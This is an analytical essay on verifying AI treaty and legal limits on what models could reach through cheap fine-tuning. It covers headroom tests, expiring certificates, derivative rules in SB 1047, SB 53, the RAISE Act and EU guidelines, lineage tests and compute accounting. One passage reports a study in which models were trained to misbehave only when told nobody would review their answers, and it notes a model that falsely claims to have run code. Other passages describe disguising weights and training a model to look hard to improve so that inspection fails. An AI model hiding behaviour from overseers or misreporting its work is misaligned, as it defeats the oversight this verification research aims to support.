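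Je and Raffel give each task a number between 0 and 1, which is higher when the model needs less data to learn the task. Their predictions of this number were off by 0.086 on average, compared with 0.124 for the next best measure. Errors of this size can greatly change the estimate of how much data the model needs. By their formula, a model needs about 780 examples of a task with a value of 0.70 to get nine-tenths of the way from its score before fine-tuning to its best score. A prediction that is off by the average amount would instead give about 325 or about 1,340 examples.

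A more serious limitation is that the method predicts how quickly a model approaches its best score, while R depends on how high that score is. Je and Raffel usually assume that the best score is about human level. On two exams covering many subjects, the model was still below 75% of human level after 10,000 examples, and the predictions were worse. Most of their tasks involved sorting text or answering questions, which are much simpler than hacking. The inspectors would also first have to calibrate the method for each family of models by fine-tuning one model from the family on other tasks.

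#### Comparing a model with a control

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) developed a test for behaviours that a model shows only in unusual circumstances. They trained five small models to misbehave in different ways when their instructions implied that nobody would review the answers, along with five well-behaved controls. They could not tell the two groups apart using ten kinds of hostile prompt.

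They then fine-tuned the models on blatant examples of the misbehaviour but let only a small share of the trainable parameters change. The models that already had the habit learned the misbehaviour faster than the controls. If too many parameters could change, both groups learned it and the difference disappeared, and if too few could, neither learned anything. A share between 3% and 25% usually avoided both problems.

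The method also worked on a habit that nobody had planted. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Training 5% of the parameters brought out 64% as much of this habit as training all of them. For angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviors that an earlier search had not found in the model, the figure was zero. All the experiments took about 541 GPU-hours, or roughly $1,600 at $3 per GPU-hour.

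An inspector could use the method to look for signs that a party has hidden a skill. But Kane and colleagues tested habits that the models were capable of but rarely showed, so their results don't establish that the method would detect hidden hacking skill. The results also don't measure how much fine-tuning it would take to add a missing skill. The inspector would also need a control model of similar size and ability that is known to lack the skill. The researchers haven't established how often the method misses a hidden habit or finds one that isn't there. Without those error rates, an inspector can't use the method to justify an accusation or a certificate.

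For now, inspectors could use these methods to choose which models to test fully. A worrying prediction would be a good reason to spend $1 million testing a snapshot, but inspectors shouldn't exempt a snapshot from full testing because of a reassuring one, especially if the party knows the prediction method and can train its model to look hard to improve.

### Writing the certificate

Suppose the inspectors run a full headroom test on the declared model and get the following hypothetical scores, which replace the earlier assumption that $10,000 would raise the model to 55%.

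| Spent on modification | Best score on T | Headroom is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12% | 0 points |
| $100 | 41% | 29 points |
| $10,000 | 58% | 46 points |
| $1 million | 63% | 51 points |

The clause proposed earlier forbids any snapshot that someone could raise above 50% using at most, for example, $50,000, 10²¹ FLOP, 5,000 training examples, three engineers and one month. If the $10,000 test stayed within all of these limits, it was enough to establish that the declared model breaks the clause, without the $1 million test.

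The scores do support a much narrower assurance. At $100, the inspectors' best copy was 9 points below the line. An honest certificate could read:

> On 1 March 2027, we tested the snapshot with the recorded hash on T, allowing one attempt per task and the standard tools. It scored 12%. With $100 of computing, 1,000 prepared examples, two engineers and one week, our best modified copy scored 41%. In nine runs, we tried training on worked solutions, reinforcement learning and two scaffolds, but not merging or learning from a stronger model. With $10,000, including $2,000 of computing, and 5,000 examples, three engineers and one month, a copy scored 58%, which we confirmed on fresh tasks. The snapshot therefore exceeds the 50% limit at this budget and at any larger one. We give no assurance about methods we did not try or about budgets above the first. The $100 result expires on 1 September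 2027, or earlier if the party changes the model, if anyone publishes a much cheaper method, or if a stronger model becomes available to learn from.

The $2,000 buys slightly less than 10²¹ FLOP at the rental price used earlier, so the test fits the clause's computing limit.

The assurance about $100 is almost no use between governments, since all of them can spend more than that. The finding about $10,000 is useful because the other parties learn from it that this snapshot is close to a forbidden model, and they have a number to argue about. The party can dispute that number by asking for the copy to be tested again, which is much easier to settle than a dispute about whether the model "has" the skill.

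The flattening of the curve is harder to interpret. The first $100 added 29 points, while the last $990,000 added only 5. The model may be near its limit, or the inspectors may have run out of ideas. If the treaty's line were at 70% instead of 50%, the inspectors could report that they had failed to cross it with $1 million. That result would be far more valuable than the assurance about $100, but they would still have to explain why another team wouldn't gain the remaining 7 points.

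### How long a certificate lasts

A certificate about cost becomes outdated because costs fall. Chips get cheaper, researchers publish better recipes, and stronger models become available to write training examples. If crossing the line costs C today, the budget in the clause is B, and costs fall by a factor of r each year, then:

years until the line is within budget = log(C/B) / log(r)

Suppose raising a different snapshot above 50% would cost $1 million, and that cost falls threefold a year. It would reach $100,000 in about 2.1 years and the clause's $50,000 in about 2.7. The threefold rate is an assumption. Reaching $100,000 would take 3.3 years if the cost fell twofold a year and one year if it fell tenfold.

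The starting figure is probably also too high, because it is based on the cheapest method the inspectors found. If the party knows a method that costs a fifth as much, the real barrier is $200,000, and it falls to $50,000 in about 1.3 years. Inspectors who account for this would set the certificate to expire after about a year instead of the nearly three years the formula appears to give.

Costs can also drop suddenly when someone publishes a new method, so an expiry date isn't enough. Tse and colleagues recommend testing again after any material change to a model's training data, later training, architecture, tools or how it is released. These triggers cover changes made by the developer, so a treaty would also need triggers for changes elsewhere, such as the release of a stronger open model.

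Nuclear inspectors decide how often to return in a similar way. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, estimates how long a state would need to turn each type of material into the metal components of a bomb. This conversion time is roughly 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, one to three months for the same materials in spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. The agency aims to detect a diversion within about one month for the first group, three months for the second, and one year for the third.

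The IAEA assumes that the state has already built and tested the equipment it needs. AI inspectors should make the same assumption, because a party can legally collect its training data and perfect its recipe on other models before it touches the declared one. Only the training run would then remain. The $2,000 of computing in the certificate buys about 670 GPU-hours at $3 each, which is around ten hours on 64 chips. Even the $1 million barrier is only about two weeks on 1,000 chips. The certificate should state both cost and conversion time, because a high cost doesn't guarantee a long conversion.

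A state's spent fuel will be about as hard to turn into a bomb next year as it is today, so the IAEA can keep the same inspection schedule for decades. But the time needed to fine-tune a saved AI model into a forbidden one keeps falling, even though the file stays the same. If a party could make a forbidden model overnight, even monthly inspections would come too late to prevent it. The IAEA has a milder version of this problem with metal that a state could convert in ten days, so it relies on seals and cameras between visits. Inspectors of AI models would likewise have to monitor the weights and the chips between tests.

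## Rules that cover every derivative and how they could be checked

An inspection certificate covers only the version of the model that was inspected, not a version the party changes later. The party could keep the certified file for the inspectors and make any number of others from it. Drafters can extend the clause to derivatives, so that the duties attached to the declared model also apply to any model made from it. The party then couldn't claim that the rule covered only the original file if a forbidden derivative turned up, but somebody would still have to find that derivative.

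### Defining a descendant

Under the simplest definition, a model is a derivative of M if someone made it from the weights of M or of another derivative of M. Without the second condition, a party could fine-tune M twice and claim that the result was unrelated to M. A model made by merging several others would be subject to the duties that apply to derivatives of each one.

Distillation fits the clause less well, because the new model may share none of the old one's weights. A clause that counted every model that had learned anything from M's output would cover far too many models. People post chatbot answers online and developers collect them with the rest of the web, so most new models have probably learned a little from several older ones. A workable clause would need a minimum threshold, such as training on data that someone deliberately generated with M.

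The duties that apply to a model can also apply to every derivative of it, so the party would have to declare each derivative, guard it and submit it for testing. The original model's score can't be reused, because a derivative of a model that scored 12% may score 55%.

Responsibility is easy to assign under a treaty, because a state can answer for everyone on its territory. This is harder under domestic law, since one company may train a model, a second fine-tune it and a third sell the result. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have each tried to divide the responsibility.

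### SB 1047 and skills that appear only after modification

California nearly wrote reachable capability into law in 2024, when the state legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the largest AI models, but the governor vetoed it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an official analysis of the March version, describes the bill's central term, "hazardous capability". A model had one if people could use it to cause, for example, at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and if such damage would be significantly harder to cause without such a model. The capability counted even if it would appear only after outside experts had fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model.

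A low score from the unmodified model would therefore not have been enough. Before training, the developer would have had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out a hazardous capability, with a margin for safety and for later modifications, and if so, certify this under penalty of perjury. Otherwise, it would have had to put safeguards in place before training and test the model afterwards.

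The bill limited R(M,B) without specifying B, since it assumed that the modifiers were experts but didn't say how much money, data or time they had. With only the word "reasonably" in place of a budget, a court might have had to decide whether a developer should have foreseen $10,000 of fine-tuning or $10 million. The comparison with what people could do without the model was a better idea. It resembles C₀ − C(M), the cost someone saves by starting from this model.

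AGORA's archived copy of a later version, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), relies on the term "covered model derivative" and no longer defines hazardous capability. A covered model was one that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and more than $100 million to train. Its derivatives were exact copies, copies modified in ways unrelated to fine-tuning, copies combined with other software, and some fine-tuned copies.

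A fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and used at most 3×10²⁵ FLOP. If the fine-tuning used that much compute or more, the copy was itself a covered model, and whoever fine-tuned it took on a developer's duties.

The $10 million minimum, which buys about 4.8×10²⁴ FLOP at the rental price used earlier, had effects the drafters probably didn't intend. An exact copy was a derivative, and so was a copy with a calculator attached, but on a literal reading, a copy that someone had fine-tuned for $10,000 was not. A lawyer could argue that the fine-tuned copy became a derivative as soon as its owner connected it to other software.

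Other parts of the bill partly filled this gap. The developer had to explain how its tests assessed the risks of "post-training modifications", a term that included fine-tuning at any price, added tools and the removal of safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. It also had to take reasonable care that people could trace a derivative's actions to that derivative. But the requirement to be able to shut models down covered only derivatives that the developer controlled, because a developer cannot shut down a copy on someone else's computer.

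### Adding later training to the total

California then passed a narrower law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* largely copies SB 53's definitions. Legislators amended it in March 2026, and it applies from January 2027. Both laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and both include the compute used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes in that total. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two, points out that later training could push a model over the threshold even if the original run stayed below it.

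This stops a developer from splitting a large training run into stages and counting only the first, but it has no practical effect on small changes. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took 6.3×10²⁴ FLOP to train, and the $9 fine-tuning run added 4.2×10¹⁸. The owner would have to repeat that run about 22 million times to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

When someone makes a small change to a copy of a model already above the threshold, the copy's total computing power still includes the original training, so the copy seems to be a frontier model too. But New York's law places its duties on frontier developers, meaning those who have used, or intend to use, that much computing power themselves. Someone who downloads the model and spends $9 changing it has not done so, and the law therefore appears to cover the new model without giving its maker any duties. Cooley still advises companies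 that fine-tune frontier models to check whether the law applies to them.

Frontier developers must also publish a new report before they deploy a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. The largest, with annual revenue above $500 million, must explain in their own safety frameworks how they decide what counts as substantial. That discretion may be tolerable for a company with a reputation to protect, but a treaty party could set the threshold wherever it liked. The report is due only on deployment. For models used in-house, the largest developers instead send the state a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, normally every three months.

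New York's original law also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). An earlier bill text from the New York State Senate required developers to describe how they tested whether someone could modify the model dangerously, combine it with other software or use it to create another model. The amended law contains neither provision.

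Even the distillation clause would not have covered cheap copying. Muennighoff and colleagues used about $21 of chip time to train a model on a thousand solutions written by a stronger model. The clause's $5 million threshold is roughly 240,000 times that amount.

### One third of the original training

In its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) says that someone who modifies another company's model should take on a provider's legal responsibilities only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

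For the 70-billion-parameter model, the one-third threshold is 2.1×10²⁴ FLOP. The $9 run falls short of it by a factor of 500,000. If the party in the treaty spent all $10,000 on chips, it would still fall short by a factor of about 440. Even undoing the earlier data filter, at up to $1.1 million, would use only about a quarter of the compute needed to reach the threshold.

A modifier who doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it must use a fallback threshold, which is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others. The model in the example took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the lower threshold would normally apply. It is 63 times lower than the threshold for a modifier who knows the true total, but the $9 run is still about 8,000 times too small to reach it.

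The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on the same amount of extra data takes more computation on a larger model. It acknowledges that few modifications meet the threshold today and expects the number to grow. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

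The line decides who has to write documentation and assess risks, so it would be unfair to judge it as a failed capability clause. Regulators have good reason not to impose those duties on every company that adapts a chatbot. The Commission also sensibly believes that the modifier should have to assess how such a large modification changes a model's systemic risk, because the original provider can't reasonably foresee it. Presumably, the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, which would make it responsible for any capabilities that could be added with up to a third of the original training compute.

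The line also doesn't apply to a provider that changes its own model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that later development by the original provider, including fine-tuning, is always part of the same model's lifecycle. This is the relevant case for the treaty because the party modifies a model it built itself. Its existing duties would continue, but the modification wouldn't create a new model with new duties.

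| Text | How it treats modified models | Who has duties | Effect of a $9 fine-tuning run |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 | Counts skills that appear only after expert modification | Original developer | Developer has to allow for it |
| SB 1047, later version | Covers copies, copies with added software and fine-tuning that costs over $10 million | Original developer, or the modifier from 3×10²⁵ FLOP | Copy is probably not a derivative, but the developer's tests must consider such changes |
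| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | Add later training to a total of 10²⁶ FLOP | Whoever used that much compute | Total hardly changes |
| EU guidelines | Treat a modifier as a provider above a third of the original compute | Original provider, and the modifier above the line | 500,000 times too small in the example |

Of these texts, only the two versions of SB 1047 required the original developer to consider what a cheap modification could do. The developer had to do this before release, while it still had the only copy. Neither version gave regulators a way to find the modified models.

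### Testing whether two models are related

If the party presents a second model and says it trained this one from scratch, comparing file hashes can't verify the claim, because the hashes will differ whether or not it is true. A lineage test looks for similarities that would be unlikely unless one model came from the other or both came from a common ancestor.

#### Comparing weights

Inspectors who can read both files can compare the weights directly. A common measure is cosine similarity. For two lists of weights a and b:

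similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

The cosine similarity between two models' lists of weights is 1 if the lists are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For unrelated lists of n random numbers centred on zero, it is typically about 1/√n away from 0, or about 0.0001 for a single matrix with 67 million weights. If fine-tuning shifts the weights in a random direction by 10% of their overall size, the similarity is still 0.995. Real weights aren't perfectly random, so inspectors would first need to measure some models they know to be unrelated, but the gap is so wide that an honest mistake is unlikely.

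The differences between the files can also show how someone modified the model. If subtracting one matrix from the other leaves a matrix of rank 16, whoever modified it almost certainly used low-rank adaptation. If inspectors suspect that the model is a merger of two others, they can subtract the common base and check whether the remainder is a mixture of the two parents' changes.

A party that expects this test can disguise the weights. It can shuffle the units inside a layer, which have no natural order, as long as it makes the matching change in the next layer. The model's answers stay the same, but the measured similarity drops to nearly zero. Inspectors can respond by matching up the units before comparing them, or by comparing properties that don't depend on their order.

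The party could also alter two matrices whose effects the model simply multiplies together. For any matrix A that has an inverse:

W₁W₂ = (W₁A)(A⁻¹W₂)

Each matrix now looks different, but their product is unchanged, so the inspectors should compare the product. Because disguises like these don't change the model's behaviour, the inspectors can also catch them by comparing answers.

Extensive further training is harder to deal with because it changes both the weights and the answers. Comparing weights does not work at all when a model is distilled into a new network, because the new network's weights start from different random numbers.

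#### Comparing answers

Inspectors who can only query the models can look for similarities in their answers. They might ask each model to pick a random number or invent a surname, because these questions have no correct answer that would make unrelated models agree. Some unrelated models will still agree because they were trained on much of the same web text.

If two unrelated models have a 20% chance of giving the same answer to each such question, they would agree on about 40 of 200, with a standard deviation of 5.7. If the suspect agrees with the declared model on 70, chance is a very poor explanation. But the result doesn't show which model came first, whether one was fine-tuned from the other or learned from its answers, or whether both learned from a third model. The party could also train the suspect to answer differently if it knew the questions.

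A company can train its models to give a strange answer to a secret question, which makes them easier to recognise. This may help it trace stolen copies, although fine-tuning can weaken the mark. The method is useless against a treaty party that intends to hide a model, because that party has no reason to mark it.

#### How many accusations would be right

How low the error rates must be depends on how many models the inspectors check. Suppose they screen 10,000 models, 20 of which are derivatives of the declared one. Their test misses 5% of derivatives and wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models. It will flag 19 derivatives and about 100 unrelated models, so only 16% of the flagged models will be derivatives. To raise that to 95%, the inspectors would have to cut the false alarm rate to about 0.01%.

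These rates are invented, and the real ones will depend on how hard someone has tried to disguise the models. A test that makes no mistakes on ordinary fine-tuned models from a public website may do badly on models that a government has disguised. Casper and colleagues list tracing models' origins among the open technical problems in managing the risks of published weights. For now, a match would justify demanding the party's training records but would be a weak basis for declaring a violation.

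Every lineage test also requires access to the suspected model's weights or answers. Such tests can expose a false statement about a model that inspectors already have, and they can link a leaked file to the party that made it. They cannot find a derivative on a machine that inspectors don't know about.

### Finding changes that nobody declares

#### Keeping and checking the weights

Guarding the weights is the most direct way to prevent secret derivatives. It works better when the party must also record each permitted change, including the parent model's hash, the training data, the recipe and the new model's hash.

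Inspectors can check such a record by repeating the run. They could afford to repeat only small parts of a pre-training run that cost $13 million, but they can repeat a $9 fine-tuning run in full. Tiny differences in how chips do arithmetic may keep the results from matching exactly, so both sides would have to agree on a tolerance. Undeclared fine-tuning remains hard to find because it needs so little computing.

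#### Accounting for computing time

Compute accounting is meant to reveal undeclared work by elimination. Scher and Thiergart describe a data centre that keeps a register of everything its chips do. Inspectors rerun a sample of the declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust. They add up the verified hours and check whether enough chip time is left over for a violation. Power meters could give an independent estimate of how heavily the chips were used.

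How well this works depends on the size of the hidden job. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month.

| Hidden job | Chip-hours | Share of the month's hours that inspectors must account for |
|---|---|---|
| Training the 70-billion-parameter model from scratch | 4.4 million | more than 39% |
| Fine-tuning with $2,000 of computing | 670 | more than 99.99% |
| The $9 fine-tuning run | 2.9 | more than 99.99996% |

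The first is easy to meet, but the last is probably impossible, because faulty chips and interrupted jobs alone will leave larger gaps in the register than it allows.

Scher and Thiergart also favour limiting how fast data can move between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but only slow ones to the outside. The slow connections can carry a model's answers but are too slow for large-scale training across many groups. They think this is feasible with minor changes to existing technology and without inspecting any code. But a group of 128 chips could still finish a fine-tuning job of 670 chip-hours on its own in a little over five hours.

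A secure device attached to each chip could save snapshots of the chip's memory, which inspectors could compare with the declared job. Scher and Thiergart estimate that one version could be ready in under two years and would fit existing chips. The device could catch small jobs because it checks what a chip is doing as well as how long it runs. But it would cover only the chips that carry it, and eight chips without one could finish the $9 run in 22 minutes.

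#### People who know

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes whistleblower programmes as relatively simple, well precedented and ready to use, but of uncertain effectiveness, because that depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. If each person who knows about a violation had a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, a secret pre-training project with 200 staff would almost certainly be reported, but a fine-tuning project with three engineers would have only a 14% chance of being reported. The 5% is an invented figure, and a party would choose its three most loyal engineers, which would make a report less likely.

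The law can make people more likely to speak up. SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks or violations, and it requires the largest developers to maintain an anonymous internal reporting channel. Cooley reports that New York removed a similar section from its law in the 2026 amendments. Under a treaty, the whistleblower may have to defy a government instead of an employer, so an offer of asylum abroad could matter more than a reporting channel.

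Inspectors could also interview staff, who might contradict one another, and intelligence agencies could look for violations independently. Neither method depends on how much computing the party used. An intercepted message about a fine-tuning run is as informative as one about a pre-training run, but a small team sends fewer messages to intercept.

### When to test a changed model again

If inspectors repeated a full headroom test after every declared change, they would soon run out of money. A certificate for one model gives some assurance, though limited, about its descendants, so inspectors can skip some of the repeat testing.

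Suppose inspectors have good evidence that nobody can raise a snapshot M above 50% for $200,000. The party then spends $30,000 turning it into M₁. Anything that someone can make from M₁ for another $170,000 could also have been made from M for $200,000, simply by making M₁ first. In general, if making M₁ from M costs c:

R(M₁, B − c) ≤ R(M, B)

So the assurance still holds for M₁, at a budget of $170,000. If the clause sets the budget at $50,000, the party can spend up to $150,000 on changes before the inspectors need to run another full test. A party that wanted to make frequent changes to its model could pay for a more expensive test at the start.

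The same subtraction applies to every part of the budget, including data, expert time and computing power. The party also can't bring in anything that the original test left out. If the inspectors never tried merging M with another model, their certificate doesn't cover merged models.

The first estimate is the weak point, because a better team might have pushed M above 50% for $200,000. The inspectors should therefore still run the ordinary version of T on every declared derivative, which costs little. If a derivative scores 52% after $30,000 of changes, the estimate for M was wrong, and the inspectors should recheck all the other certificates based on it.

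The EU has a milder kind of repeat assessment. A provider whose model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train can argue to the European Commission that the model poses no systemic risk. If the Commission agrees, the provider must notify it again when the facts behind the decision change substantially. The Commission does not accept safeguards that the provider has added or promised as grounds for an exemption.

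All of these arrangements depend on the party declaring its changes, and a party that intends to cheat will declare only the harmless ones.

### After the weights are public

Many of these checks stop working once a developer publishes the weights. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model it ran on its own servers, after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI couldn't withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because people were downloading its weights more than three million times a month. Closing the download page would make a model harder to get, but people could keep using the copies they already had.

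Once a model's weights are public, guarding them is pointless. Repeat tests cover only the changes that people choose to declare, and Casper and colleagues note that open models often pass between many people in several countries. Compute accounting can still reveal a very large modification in a monitored data centre, but not a $9 fine-tuning run. Someone working alone has no colleagues to report them, though whistleblowers can still expose an organised project.

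Lineage tests become somewhat easier to use, because anyone can obtain the ancestor for comparison. A website that hosts models could compare each upload with known ones and apply the original's restrictions to its descendants. Investigators could also identify the ancestor of a model seized after an attack. These checks would still miss derivatives that nobody uploads or seizes.

The duty to test before release also still applies, because the developer holds every copy at that stage. Publishing the model makes this test more important, since it is the last chance to act on a bad result. It also changes the appropriate testing budget, because the developer must allow for every method people will invent for as long as copies exist. An expiring certificate makes little sense for a published model, because nobody can recall the copies when the certificate lapses.

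### Compute limits and capability tests

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers rules on activities that use thousands of chips for several months and deliberately leaves out smaller ones. Running 2,000 chips for three months provides 4.3 million chip-hours, which is about what the 70-billion-parameter model took to train and about 6,400 times as much as the $2,000 fine-tuning job used. The paper's conclusion that six largely independent kinds of verification could eventually give states confidence therefore doesn't extend to a clause that a party can break with $10,000.

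The paper has a good reason for limiting verification to large-scale computing. Verification can leak secrets, hold back innovation and concentrate power, and the limit is one of the paper's safeguards against these risks. To catch every fine-tuning run, inspectors would have to monitor universities, hospitals, small companies and perhaps individuals with a few good graphics cards. Many governments would refuse to allow this, and they might well be right.

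The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans further training starting at 10²³ FLOP, a threshold 21 times lower than the EU's for the 70-billion-parameter model. It allows smaller modifications because it also stops anyone from building much stronger models to modify. This is coherent as long as further training could add little dangerous capability to the models already in circulation. Better training methods could undermine it by letting modifications below the limit add more capability, so a treaty might also have to restrict research on those methods. Inspectors could look for forbidden research through search warrants, reviews of training code and whistleblowers, but much of it would resemble ordinary software work.

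Scher and Thiergart also consider a limit on pre-training compute imperfect. They use it as a stand-in for something harder to specify, such as international approval of a full argument that a system is safe. They expect that agreements may later have to cover post-training and the compute a model uses when answering.

Training compute is most misleading for a small model that has learned from a large one, because the small model can be far more capable than its compute suggests. Lawmakers have allowed for this. The European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, however little compute it took to train. The March 2024 version of SB 1047 covered any model that developers could expect to match one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP on common benchmarks. Both rules use tests to bring models under regulation, and a high score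 is good evidence for doing so. Neither rule requires anyone to treat a low score as proof that a skill is absent.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* also cautions that proving a model scores below some number doesn't settle whether the rule addresses the underlying concern. For the imaginary treaty, a limit on headroom would address it better than a limit on the score. The remaining problem is choosing a budget for the headroom test.

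Compute accounting offers a way to choose the budget for headroom tests. Inspectors could use the accounting to rule out large secret modifications, and the tests to find out what small ones could achieve. The test budget should then be at least as large as the compute needed for the biggest modification that might go undetected.

Suppose inspectors can account for 99.9% of the hours in the 10,000-chip data centre. The unaccounted-for 0.1% is 7,200 chip-hours a month, enough for about 10²² FLOP at a cost of $21,600. If inspectors test the party's models every three months, the party could use about 3×10²² FLOP between tests. The budget of 10²¹ FLOP in the clause proposed earlier would therefore be about thirty times too small.

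Machines outside the monitored data centres raise the figure further. If the treaty exempts clusters of up to sixteen chips, a single exempt cluster can perform about 2×10²³ FLOP in a year, twice the amount at which the draft treaty bans further training, for roughly $420,000. A party with a hundred such clusters could try a hundred recipes and keep the best result. The parties would have to pay for much larger headroom tests, inspect more often or monitor smaller machines.
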